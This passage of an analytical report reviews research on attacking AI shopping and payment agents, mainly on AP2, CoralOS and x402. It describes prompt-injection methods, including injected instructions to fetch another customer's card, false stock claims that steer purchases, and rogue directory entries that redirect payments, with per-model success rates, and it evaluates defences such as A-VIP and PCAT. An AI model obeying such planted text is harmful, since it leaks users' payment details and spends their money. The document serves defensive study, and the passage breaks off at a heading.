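| Attack | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch another user's payment details (Vault Whisper) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 78.6–95.7% |
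| Create an order that differs from the display (Branded Whisper) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42.3–68.8% |
| Shift the choice with a false claim (Selection Whisper) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63.4–81.4% |

The third rate isn't directly comparable with the other two because it comes from a different model. AP2's sample agents specify Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The false claim worked in only 23.3% of trials on the older model, so upgrading would have made it about three times as likely to work.

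The researchers also improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds and reported the results of the final round. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then 56%. Reporting the final round is reasonable because real attackers can rewrite their text too, but a careless first attempt would probably do much worse.

Selection Whisper counted as successful when the agent recommended the more expensive product, which happened in 73.3% of trials. Those recommendations didn't necessarily lead to a loss, because a user of the sample software still has to approve the order. But a user who has just heard that the cheaper cartridge no longer exists has little reason to object.

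### Which models resisted

Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Of the two models they tested from other companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended the more expensive product in 41.1% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, asked the merchant about availability, or proposed a third product.

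Google's more capable models did not do better. The false claim worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61.9% of trials and on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first appeared to resist every time, but only because a length limit had cut off its replies before they named a product and the scoring had counted these unfinished replies as refusals.

The attack also works outside AP2. The researchers repeated it on two unrelated systems for running agents, and the false claim changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS. Without the claim, no agent on either system chose the more expensive product.

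They then tried Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the misleading sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant retrieved the same sentence from a web page, it followed the claim in all 12. Three other phrasings on web pages each succeeded in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, and a page without any false claim never changed the recommendation. Google's protection apparently covers text entered in the chat but not text the assistant retrieves, which is how it normally receives merchants' text. A premium version of the assistant followed the claim in 11 of 13 trials. In one of the other two, it correctly identified the page as a test of prompt injection.

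Louck and colleagues go too far in concluding that a purchaser can't specify, verify or buy resistance to these attacks. Part of their evidence is a separate test of the payment-details attack, which succeeded in 95% and 85% of 20 trials each on two models with the same price. This shows only that a buyer can get two poor models for the same money. Across the whole test, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% on GLM-5.2 to 100% on Mistral Large 3. The rates for two Google models were 5% and 95%, so a buyer can't judge a model by the company that made it. But a clinic that controls its own agent can choose a model that did well in the test.

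Anyone can test an agent with AP2-WhisperBench, the study's public set of 1,544 scenarios. The core set has 390 attacks and 1,050 honest listings, and another 104 scenarios present false facts about products, prices and payees. Running the core set on eight models cost $7.35. A good score would be evidence that an agent resists these attacks, but not a guarantee, because developers can train their models on public tests and the set leaves out attacks that unfold over several messages.

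The conclusion is more convincing when applied to Google as the protocol's owner. Google can't decide which models its partners run, so AP2 has to be safe with the weaker ones.

### Why a false claim is hard to refuse

Google says that distinguishing trusted user commands from untrusted content is a critical challenge for agents. Still, a model trained to disregard injected commands can refuse instructions in a product description to fetch another customer's card or add a cleaning kit.

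A false claim that a cartridge has been discontinued contains no command, and it is the kind of information the agent is supposed to use. An agent that ignored stock levels would keep ordering products that never arrive. A filter can't remove the false claims without also removing true ones, because they look the same.

Louck and colleagues promoted the same kind of product first with an instruction and then with a false fact. Recent Claude Opus models followed the instruction in 3.3% to 4.4% of trials, and xAI's Grok models in 52.2% to 58.9%. The false fact worked in 71.8% of trials across 27 models from six companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 trials and accepted the false fact in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios weren't matched, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the other results. Moonshot's Kimi K3 accepted the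 false fact in 3.1% of trials, and Claude Opus 5 never accepted it.

Some models resisted, so developers can reduce the problem, probably by training models to check a seller's factual claims. If another shop sells the cheaper cartridge, the agent can expose the lie with one query to that shop. If the same shop sells both cartridges, it can repeat its claim or refuse to sell the $90 one, so asking again doesn't help. This is close to bait and switch, in which a shop advertises a bargain to bring customers in and then sells them something more expensive. The agent's best response is to look for the cartridge elsewhere, as a person would.

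### How much a spending limit prevents

AP2's security guidance assumes that some descriptions will mislead agents, so it relies on constraints to keep the financial effect of a bad choice "strictly bounded".

Suppose the clinic's agent reads a false statement in a listing that the maker has discontinued the $90 cartridge and replaced it with a $98 one. The agent orders 20 of the $98 cartridges from an approved shop for $1,960. That is below the manager's $2,000 limit, so the order passes every check and the clinic pays $160 more than it needed to.

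The limit has done what AP2 promises, but how much it protects the clinic depends on the number the manager chose. If the goods arrive and are worth their honest price, the most a misleading description can cost the clinic on one order is the limit minus the best honest total, or $2,000 − $1,800 = $200. Lowering the limit to $1,850 would reduce this to $50, but it would also block every order whenever the honest price rose above $92.50 a cartridge. The manager could list the $90 cartridge as the only acceptable product, but then she would have made the choice herself, and the agent could do little more than place the order.

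Constraints also have to be filled in. Google's sample software includes two shopping agents, and Louck and colleagues found that the one for users who are present creates mandates with no constraints. The software finds no violations when the list of constraints is empty, so every order passes.

In AP2's design, constraints stand in for a user who has left, while a user who is present approves the actual order, so the missing limit is less serious than it sounds. It still matters because the approval screen shows the manager a $98 cartridge and a total but not the false claim that led to them. Developers also tend to build on sample code, and this sample includes no reminder to add a limit.

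The other sample agent, which buys while the user is absent, does set a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. Louck and colleagues applied these two limits to the orders that false claims had altered in their tests. The payee list rejected all 634 redirected payments. A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices, but it allowed all 597 orders with an extra item because the total had not changed. A tight maximum also stopped all 567 orders for a more expensive product, but a generous budget would have allowed them. The researchers did not run the false-claim attack on this second agent from start to finish, so its success rate there is unknown.

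No constraint can prevent the theft of payment details, because the agent asks the wallet for payment methods before any order exists, when there is no completed mandate to check. Google accepted the researchers' report of this flaw as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it, but the sample software still had the flaw when the researchers wrote their paper.

### What A-VIP checks

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), which runs beside the agent and compares each step towards payment with what the user authorised. Its main checks do not assess whether a product description is honest.

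The first check protects the credential lookup. The agent now gives the wallet only the current session number instead of an email address, and the wallet uses the login to identify the customer. The wallet then issues a token that works once, for one order, at one merchant and for a limited time. A product description that names the dental practice can't make the agent retrieve the practice's credentials, because the agent has no way to request another customer's credentials.

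The researchers verified this design with a model checker, which explores every possible state of a small formal model. Theirs had three users and three merchants. They acknowledge that a wallet could stop the leak more simply by refusing to open accounts that don't belong to the current session. Wallet providers should have this ordinary access control anyway. The token also prevents another merchant from reusing a stolen authorisation, but both wallets and payment processors would have to change their systems to support it.

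The second check is a form of payee binding, which ties the account being paid to the seller's verified identity. A-VIP rejects the order unless the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product. The manager doesn't have to name the shop in advance, so this check still works when the agent chooses the seller.

Next, A-VIP compares the order with what the shop displayed. The software saves each product, price and currency when the shop shows them. The signed order must contain only products from that record, at the recorded prices and in quantities no larger than the user requested. The total must equal the sum of the lines. An order fails if it includes an unrequested $60 cleaning kit or charges $98 for a cartridge displayed at $90. Tax and delivery pass if they appear as separate lines that the shop displayed or the user authorised.

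This comparison depends on an accurate record of the display. Louck and colleagues leave the recording to "the honest shopping agent", which is hard to reconcile with AP2's rule that every agent is a potential attacker. Ordinary code outside the model would have to make the record, because a misled model could corrupt the evidence A-VIP relies on.

Finally, A-VIP checks the mandates themselves. It rejects reused mandates, mandates that stay valid for too long, and any second signed order under the same approval.

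Together, the checks on the order and its mandates rejected all seven kinds of altered order in the study. The researchers report that A-VIP rejected no honest orders, but they measured this on only 68 orders that matched their displays, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 5.3%. They also argue that correct arithmetic can't reject a correct order. That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many real shops display every charge before checkout.

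A-VIP also scans descriptions for suspicious text. The scanner wrongly blocked none of 1,000 ordinary orders, but it blocked 12% of 50 difficult texts, such as long returns policies and software documentation. When the researchers had language models repeatedly reword malicious text to get past the scanner, it missed 79% of the Branded Whisper instructions and 17% of the Vault Whisper ones. They therefore treat the scanner as a secondary warning.

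### What A-VIP can only refer to the user

All 68 orders that A-VIP correctly classified as consistent resulted from successful Selection Whisper attacks. Each contained a real product at its displayed price, so it passed the checks.

A-VIP's spending rule for these cases finds the cheapest product that meets the user's stated requirements and asks the user to confirm if the agent has chosen a more expensive one. The rule flagged all 68 orders, which was nearly inevitable because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. It would miss a dishonest seller whose product was the cheapest, or who bundled an unwanted accessory into a single listing.

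The rule also interrupts legitimate purchases. The researchers tested it on 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It required confirmation for all 16 requests that gave no budget, but for none of the 8 that gave one, since it treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount.

This is a serious weakness for the clinic, because the manager has stated a budget of $2,000 and the rule would apparently let the $1,960 order through without asking her. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions "while leaving the coverage intact", but if honest purchases within the budget skip confirmation, dishonest ones must too. Elsewhere they say that purchases within a generous budget do go to the user for confirmation, so the paper is inconsistent.

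A better rule for the clinic would ignore the budget and require the manager's approval whenever the agent passes over a matching product that is, say, more than 5% cheaper per unit. With a $90 cartridge as the alternative, any order above about $94.50 would need approval. The manager would see the $98 order with both prices on the screen and could ring the shop. This rule would interrupt her more often, sometimes when the cheaper cartridge really was out of stock. People who see too many such requests tend to approve them without reading, which Louck and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their own rule.

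### Defences at other points

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work of securing agents between model developers and the companies that deploy agents. Developers still have to improve their models' defences against prompt injection, while deployers can use established security controls that don't depend on the model. Louck and colleagues sort the available defences in more detail, by when they act during a purchase.

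| Where the defence acts | Examples | Effect on a false stock claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Meta SecAlign | Little, unless training also covers factual claims | The deployer or protocol owner may not control the model |
| Before the model reads the text | StruQ, text scanners | Little, because the claim looks like ordinary product information | Attackers can reword; some honest text gets blocked |
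| After the model decides, before it acts | CaMeL, MELON, Task Shield | Probably limited | Extra computing, delay or lost usefulness |
| On the signed order, before payment | AP2 constraints, A-VIP | Can cap the cost or ask the user | Can't see why the agent chose the product |
| After payment | Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | None | The money has already gone |

Meta SecAlign trains a model to reject injected instructions. StruQ marks the boundary between instructions and data, which requires access to the model. Neither has an obvious way to deal with a false statement that contains no instruction. Claude Opus 5's behaviour suggests that training could eventually do more, and Louck and colleagues found alignment training to be the strongest protection in their experiments.

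CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Zhang and others, separates a privileged part of the agent, which can take actions, from a quarantined part, which handles untrusted text. Text in a toner listing then has no direct route to the payment tool. This should work well against commands. It would probably do less against a false stock claim, because the agent still relies on information in the listing to choose a cartridge. Louck and colleagues did not test CaMeL on their attacks. They report that it reduces the agent's usefulness by several percentage points, meaning that the agent completes fewer of its legitimate tasks.

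MELON runs the model a second time and compares the results, which adds seconds of delay. Task Shield uses a model to judge whether each action serves the user's task, at about one dollar per thousand requests. Louck and colleagues consider the delay and expense of such checks too great for a payment gateway, which handles huge numbers of small transactions. But a clinic placing an $1,800 order could sensibly add one of them, because a tenth of a cent and a few seconds are trivial for a purchase that size.

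In the study's test of 24 attacks, A-VIP's text scanner did better than simple imitations of four published defences. The researchers built these imitations largely from keyword rules and didn't test the trained systems. They also left out CaMeL, MELON and Task Shield, so the study doesn't settle which of these defences is best.

The clinic could combine these defences by running a model that resists false claims, keeping a short list of approved shops, setting a price limit per cartridge and having ordinary code compare each order with the display. The resistant model would make the $98 order less likely, and the price limit could stop it. The shop list and the order check would catch redirected payments and unrequested items.

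Records made after payment are mainly useful in a dispute, and here they may help the shop rather than the clinic. The signed mandates and receipts for the $1,960 order show an authorised purchase at the displayed price. Unless the clinic's software separately saved the product page, the manager would have trouble proving that the shop made the false claim.

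## False directory entries that redirect a payment

In the tests on AP2, a list of permitted payees stopped every redirected payment, but someone had to know the right account to list. An agent hiring a service for the first time often gets the account from a directory, or from a server whose address the directory supplies. An attacker who controls what the directory returns can therefore misdirect a payment even if the seller is honest.

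Louck demonstrated such an attack in July 2026 on CoralOS, server software that lets agents hire other agents and pay them through escrow on the Solana blockchain. The attack has three stages, each of which exploits a different missing check in CoralOS.

### The attack on CoralOS

Suppose the clinic's agent runs on CoralOS and needs another agent to handle the $1,800 toner payment. CoralOS fetches a description of the payment agent from its directory and uses it without checking a signature or comparing it with the fingerprint of an approved version, so it has no proof that the description came unaltered from a trusted publisher. Louck set up a rogue directory server, and CoralOS accepted its entry, which contained instructions for agents to send money to the attacker's wallet. A real attacker would first have to take over the genuine directory or hijack the connection to it.

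CoralOS gives each agent a secret that identifies it during a session. CoralOS puts this secret in the web address the agent connects to, and by default it writes those addresses to its logs. Anyone who can read the logs, such as a monitoring company, can copy the secret and act as the agent, because CoralOS does not otherwise check that the caller is the agent that received the secret.

Louck obtained a secret within 138 milliseconds of a session starting and used it to connect. He found it in a log entry where the agent's process had recorded its own settings. He proposes moving the secret from the web address to a request header. That would close the leak he describes, in which the secret appears in logged web addresses, but the log entry he used would still expose it.

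At the last stage, CoralOS gets the payment wallet's address from the hired agent's server and makes that wallet the beneficiary of the escrow, without checking that it belongs to the seller. Louck ran this part of the software against a rogue server, and the software accepted the attacker's address. He couldn't complete a transfer on Solana's test network because of a limit on free test coins.

Louck ran all three stages together and lists "financial theft" among the results, though it would be more accurate to say that CoralOS prepared a payment to the attacker. The stages also depend on each other less than the word "chain" suggests. A rogue server can supply its own wallet address without the stolen secret, and controlling a directory doesn't give an attacker access to the buyer's logs. The false entry and the unchecked wallet would be enough to redirect the toner payment.

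### Six root causes and 33 findings

Louck also examined Google's sample code for AP2 and Fetch.ai uAgents, a Python framework for agents that find each other through a directory called the Almanac. He found 33 structural vulnerabilities across the three platforms and sorted them by root cause.

| Root cause | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts directory content without checking its integrity | 3 | The false CoralOS entry |
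| Software takes a payment destination from an untrusted source | 3 | The unchecked wallet |
| Credentials appear where other people can read them | 4 | The secret in the web address |
| Software checks a payment and records it in separate steps | 9 | A payment token that works twice |
| Software doesn't limit what a caller may do | 13 | A wallet service that issues credentials to any agent with a valid mandate |
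| An agent obeys instructions in a false description | Not counted separately | The text in the CoralOS entry |

The first five causes are structural, and the last depends on the model. The numbers add up to 32 because the table leaves out one finding, the three-stage attack, which combines vulnerabilities already listed.

Some findings fit their categories poorly. For example, a missing limit on message size is listed among the flaws in checking and recording payments. One "payment destination" finding is a bug in uAgents that saves a different wallet key from the one in use, so after a restart the agent has a new wallet and can't reach the money in the old one. This is serious, but it doesn't need an attacker. The 33 findings are better read as a list of defects, not all of which let someone steal a payment.

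The strength of the evidence also varies by platform.

| Platform | Shown on running software | Reproduced in isolation or inferred from another finding | Argued from code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoralOS | 9 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Fetch.ai uAgents | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| AP2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 14 |

The live uAgents test resembles the CoralOS attack. Louck pointed the genuine software at a rogue Almanac, and the software sent a message containing a dummy payment credential to his server. In the live AP2 test, a sample merchant server answered a client that had not identified itself.

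Reading the code can show that a check is missing, but not that a company running the software has no other protection in front of it. This also limits AIP-Bench, the public benchmark Louck built from these attacks. It scores them by fixed rules, such as whether the attacker's wallet appears in the payment request, so results are repeatable and don't depend on scoring by another model. For findings based on reading the code, however, the rule only checks whether the flawed code is present.

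Louck calls the three systems "production agentic commerce platforms". For AP2, that description is hard to reconcile with *Beyond the Mandate*, which reported in August 2026 that no complete public AP2 deployment, production or prototype, was available to test. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. Three of Louck's 14 AP2 findings are specific to the Python version of that code and absent from the Go version. Another three are gaps in the specification, which would matter more because every implementer could inherit them.

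Google's vulnerability reward programme declined the AP2 reports. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not responded when Louck published. A newer release of CoralOS fixed one of its 11 findings, a race condition in the payment budget, and left the code behind the other ten unchanged.

### How eight models responded

CoralOS fetches directory entries with ordinary code, so the false entry always reached the model. Louck tested eight models to measure how often they obeyed the false instruction, using three wordings of it and three settings for how much the models' answers vary. Louck ran each combination 20 times, for 180 trials per model and 1,440 in total. An attack counted as successful only if the model selected the attacker's wallet for the payment, so quoting the wallet's address in a refusal didn't count.

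| Model | Year of release | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 100% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 2025 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0% |

Half of these models date from 2024 and were well behind the leading ones by July 2026, so the individual rates are weak evidence of how a new buying agent would behave. The rates probably still vary widely. The September tests on AP2, which included newer models, also found success rates from 0% to 100% for one attack.

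Louck concludes that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, matters more than size. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, did resist every time, while GPT-4o usually obeyed. But the study didn't measure training, and Llama, which Louck classes as "non-aligned", obeyed in only 10% of trials. He also reports average success rates of 48% to 56% for the three wordings, which is slightly inconsistent with the average of about 47% across the eight models.

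Choosing a resistant model would protect the clinic from instructions in a false entry, but not from the unchecked wallet address. CoralOS requests the address and puts it into the escrow without involving the model, so even Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not have flagged it.

### Marketplaces and shared tools

*Beyond the Mandate* covers AP2 more broadly. Of its 48 threats, the 13 in the supply-chain and trust-root family concern things AP2 relies on before it checks any mandate. Six involve the origin of software, models or an agent's built-in instructions. Four involve discovery, including a malicious directory and a tampered Agent Card, the file that lists an agent's abilities and address. The other three involve the identity of tool servers and other parties during a purchase.

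The researchers rated eight of the 48 threats high in at least one type of deployment. Three of the eight belong to this family: changed instructions in part of an agent, a downgrade to an older version of AP2, and confusion between similarly named tools. A malicious directory is not among the eight, which may partly reflect the scoring formula:

score = 0.97 × (C + A) / 2

C is a conventional severity score out of 10. A is the sum of ten factors specific to agents, such as autonomy and tool use, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. An overall score of 7.0 or more is rated high. Reuse of a signed mandate has a C of 8.9 but an A of only 4.0, so its overall score is 6.3, or medium. Even a flaw with the maximum C of 10 needs an A of at least 4.5 to rate high. The formula therefore tends to rate threats that involve the model higher than structural ones. Eight outside raters matched the researchers' severity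 bands in 111 of 120 ratings, so the method is fairly consistent, but that doesn't make "medium" threats safe to ignore.

Marketplaces add risk because the buyer's agent deals with one company while another fills the order. The clinic might sign a mandate naming the marketplace, which then passes the toner order to a seller the clinic never sees. If the cartridges don't arrive, the mandate doesn't identify the seller responsible.

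Sellers on a marketplace may also share a payment service. In one demonstration in *Beyond the Mandate*, the service stores approved payment tokens without recording which merchant each one is for. A dishonest merchant uses its own legitimate access to look up other transactions and receives a token belonging to a rival's customer. The fix is to record the merchant with each token and release it only to that merchant.

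In another demonstration, a competitor's tool server offers a tool with almost the same name as the official tool for price quotes, so some requests go to the competitor. The competitor returns correct prices to avoid notice and collects details of live transactions. It then uses those details to make the wallet service perform operations reserved for other parties. The researchers recommend pinning each tool name to one server for the whole session, so that a similarly named tool never receives the request.

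The downgrade attack needs only a false Agent Card whose identifier for AP2 has the digit 1 in place of the letter l. An agent that compares identifiers loosely accepts the card and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks the protection against reused mandates that version 0.2 added. An exact comparison would prevent this, as long as the agent abandons the purchase when the identifiers differ.

The researchers ran these demonstrations on a testbed they built, which contained the mistakes the attacks rely on. The demonstrations show what loose matching or a badly organised token store could lead to, but not how common such mistakes are.

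*Beyond the Mandate* also offers a scanner that looks for these threats in an AP2 system. It examines code and settings, uses a model to compare what the different parties accept, and runs trial attacks against a test copy. With all three methods enabled, its average results on the testbed were:

| Deployment | Threats present | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tool servers for buyer and merchant | 5 | 80% |
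| Several agents on each side | 5 | 60% |
| Marketplace | 2 | 50% |
| Shared tool server | 6 | 100% |

Only the comparison between parties found the confused tool name. The marketplace result is based on two threats, and the scanner missed one of them in every run. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate. A warning from the scanner is worth investigating, but a clean result would be weak evidence of safety.

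### Signed directory entries

Digital signatures can prevent some false entries. *Beyond the Mandate* describes Agent Cards as unsigned under the specification. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) explain more precisely in *We Have All the Cards* that version 1.0 includes an optional field for signatures. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for one agent framework, treats signing a card and verifying it as separate options, and a signed card doesn't protect a buyer whose software never checks the signature.

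Louck proposes a defence called PCAT, a program that sits between agents and the services they use. A directory must sign each response, along with the time and a single-use number, and PCAT blocks unsigned responses. In the test, PCAT blocked the false CoralOS entry and accepted a signed one.

This check needs directories to sign their responses, which CoralOS's directory doesn't do, although Louck describes PCAT as requiring no changes to the platforms. He generated the signing key himself for the test. Until the real directory starts signing, PCAT would block its legitimate entries too.

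Signatures made by the directory would stop someone who hijacks the connection, but probably not someone who takes over the directory's server, because the server needs access to the signing key to sign each response as it sends it. Louck suggests adding the publisher's signature or keeping a public log of entries. A publisher can sign its card once and keep the key elsewhere, so an attacker couldn't forge the card just by taking over the directory.

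### Payee binding

PCAT also includes payee binding, which A-VIP applied to AP2 orders. In PCAT's version, the seller publishes a document on its own website that lists its cryptographic keys and permitted wallets. Before a payment, PCAT fetches the document and checks that the seller holds the right key and that the wallet is on the list. In Louck's test, it accepted the authorised wallet and rejected all six bad cases, including a forged proof and a revoked identity. If nobody has set up the service that looks up these documents, PCAT records the payment and lets it through.

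This would have caught the wallet replacement on CoralOS if the clinic knew which seller it meant to pay. It wouldn't help if an attacker took over the seller's website and changed the list.

*TessIndex* (2026) proposes a directory that cryptographically links an agent's identity to its wallet, so looking up a seller also returns its account.

The payment must stay tied to the service the agent chose until the money is transferred. One of the 18 security properties in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* requires the provider and payment terms at the time of payment to be consistent with the service the agent selected from the directory. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines how a crypto wallet's signature can permit more than the purchase mandate intended, and proposes that the wallet's authorisation include a fingerprint of the order.

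Software should also treat a missing payee as an error. In a demonstration in *Beyond the Mandate*, a merchant's tool returns a price but no payee, and the agent creates a mandate that permits payment to anyone. The recommended fix is for the approval screen to show that the payee restriction is missing and block signing unless the user explicitly agrees.

Marketplaces weaken payee binding because the verified payee may be the marketplace itself. The check then passes whichever hidden seller receives the order.

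### Checking callers and preventing double payment

Even when the payee is correct, software must check who is requesting the payment. The sample AP2 merchant server in Python lets any program that can reach it complete a checkout. PCAT requires the caller to present an identity token registered for that operation. In Louck's tests, it rejected an anonymous caller and an unregistered one.

The token appears to be reusable, so a thief who copied it from a log could use it as easily as a copied CoralOS session secret. *Beyond the Mandate* proposes a stronger check in which the caller signs each request. The signature covers the caller's identity, the caller's role and the transaction, so a copied signature would not work for a different purchase.

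AP2's sample code allows the double-spending race described earlier because it marks a payment token as used only after making the payment. PCAT's single-use payment state prevents this by checking and marking the token in one indivisible step. Louck repeated his two-process test with PCAT and found no double spending. Four copies of PCAT sharing one database also allowed none in 200 trials. The copies must share a database because separate records would let each copy approve the same token once.

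### How much PCAT covers

Louck reports that PCAT reduced the success rate to zero for nine of ten attacks on the three platforms. For the tenth, the secret in the web address, it only gave a warning, because CoralOS itself has to move the secret. PCAT blocked none of 10,000 legitimate requests, and its slowest check took about a fifth of a millisecond, excluding network time.

Louck says this eliminates structural attacks in four of the five categories, while in the fifth, exposed credentials, PCAT only issues warnings. The claim covers only attacks that pass through PCAT's position in the network, which excludes 14 of the 33 findings. Those 14 include eight of the 13 findings about limits on callers, the largest category. One of the eight is AP2's failure to enforce its limits on payees. A company using PCAT would still have to fix these flaws in the affected software.

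### Dishonest sellers with valid entries

None of these defences establishes that a seller is honest. Suppose the fake toner shop registers with a directory under its own name, signs its entry and links its own wallet to that identity. The clinic's agent orders 20 cartridges at $80 each and pays $1,600 to the wallet in the entry. The signature is genuine, the payee matches, the caller has permission and the payment happens only once, but the shop never ships the toner.

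*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Agent Cards as "fundamentally self-claims" and notes that storing them on a blockchain doesn't make them accurate. Ratings from earlier buyers could help, but they accumulate slowly.

There is a little evidence about what sellers publish. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two reviewers classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency service and included an instruction for AI systems to make the service their top recommendation. The reviewers judged only the text, so the study doesn't show whether any of these services stole money or delivered what they promised.

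The researchers also tested whether models could flag the 28 suspicious or malicious cards. GPT-5.5 found 25 of them but also flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 found all 28 but flagged almost half of the benign ones. A directory could have a person review the 39 cards GPT-5.5 flagged, but an agent that rejected them automatically would lose 14 apparently honest suppliers. Neither approach would catch a fake toner shop whose card looked like any other shop's.

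The directory therefore has to vet sellers before admitting them, and buyers still need precautions such as small first orders. Signatures are more useful after a fraud, because they let the directory identify and remove the right seller. The scammer can then register under a new name, unless the directory makes that expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that sellers forfeit if they cheat.

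## What card and stablecoin payments can stop or reverse

If the clinic's agent has paid $1,600 to a fake toner shop, the chance of getting the money back depends largely on how it paid. Banks can refuse a card payment before it goes through and reverse it afterwards. A stablecoin payment settles within seconds, and after that usually only the recipient can return the money.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. x402 payments mostly use USDC, a stablecoin from the American company Circle.

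### Paying through x402

Suppose the clinic's agent wants to know the wholesale price of a cartridge, and a data service charges one cent per lookup. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, describe an exchange that would run as follows:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the price.
2. The service replies "402 Payment Required" and states the amount, the token and the account to pay.
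3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The service passes the payment to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain.
5. The service sends the data once the payment has settled.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 130 million x402 transactions up to May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since late 2025. Most purchases seem to be tiny. The median price was one cent and the highest was $34 among up to 2,835 listed services that charge a fixed price for a varying amount of computing. So x402 currently suits the lookup much better than the toner order.

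In the usual "exact" type of payment, the signature fixes the payee, the amount, an expiry time and a number that works only once, but not what the buyer is paying for. In a controlled test, Ling and colleagues signed a payment for one item and used it to get a different item at the same price in all 100 attempts. The seller still received the right amount, so this matters mainly to sellers who limit stock or access.

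The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, uses the same 402 reply. According to Mao and colleagues, a buyer can pay with a single charge or open a session, in which it puts a deposit in escrow and signs vouchers as it uses the service. A session suits an agent that makes hundreds of lookups, because the vouchers don't have to go through the blockchain one by one. It also limits the buyer's loss to the deposit.

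### Paying with a card token

An agent can pay by card without the card number if the card network issues a token, a substitute number with restrictions on its use. For example, a token might work only for one agent, at one merchant, for up to $2,000. A thief who copies a token restricted to a toner shop can't spend it at an electronics shop, and the bank can cancel the token without replacing the card.

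Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check which agent it is dealing with. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists for approved agents. Each signature applies to one website and expires quickly, so a dishonest shop can't reuse it elsewhere. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents before they receive tokens, so the bank can see that an agent made the payment and which one.

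Neither system can detect whether a false listing has misled the agent. The bank's fraud checks might flag an unusual purchase, but detecting one is harder than checking whether a payment breaks a rule. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested fraud detection combined with agent limits on synthetic transactions. The combination caught every payment outside an agent's permitted scope but only 72% of payments by compromised agents. Nobody has yet confirmed these rates on real purchases by agents.

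### Who can refuse, freeze or reverse a payment

| Stage | USDC through x402 | Card token |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent authorises the payment | The buyer's wallet software can refuse to sign | The buyer or the bank can limit or suspend the token |
| Between authorisation and settlement | The facilitator can refuse to submit the payment; the buyer may have a few seconds to cancel it or move the money | The buyer's bank can decline the payment; the shop can cancel it |
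| After settlement | The payee can send a refund; Circle can freeze the tokens | The shop can send a refund; the buyer's bank can start a chargeback |

The facilitator gives the buyer limited protection because the seller chooses it. Under the usual method for USDC, a dishonest seller can also bypass the facilitator, since anyone who holds the signed payment can submit it to the blockchain.

A freeze is also weaker than a reversal because it stops the holder from moving the tokens but doesn't return them to the buyer. Circle has to freeze the tokens before the thief exchanges them for an asset Circle doesn't control.

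In a chargeback, the buyer's bank reclaims the payment from the shop's bank under the card network's rules, often up to about four months later. The clinic would have a strong case if the toner never arrived. Its case would be much weaker if the agent had bought the $98 cartridge because of a false claim, since the shop could show that it delivered what the agent ordered. Any legal right to a refund is separate from these rules.

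### The wrong payee

With either method, an attacker who intercepts a properly restricted payment can't simply change who receives it. An x402 signature becomes invalid if anyone alters the payee, and the bank should decline a card token restricted to one merchant if another merchant tries to use it.

These protections don't help if the agent had the wrong payee from the start, as in the CoralOS attack, where a rogue server supplied the attacker's wallet address. The x402 payment would go through normally. To take a card payment, the attacker would at least need a merchant account, so the bank would have a business to identify and an account to claim the money from.

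Sellers can also influence which payee an agent picks. Li and colleagues simulated a directory of x402 services and added one listing per category with a name and description written to appeal to AI models. Across 12 categories, three models chose the attacker's service in 69% to 72% of decisions. When the researchers used ordinary-looking listings under different names, the models chose them in 27.5% of decisions with one listing per category and 60.2% with five. The models chose the attacker's listings less often in crowded categories such as cryptocurrency, where five listings were chosen in at most 20% of any model's decisions.

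An approved-supplier list would keep such listings out.

### An inflated price

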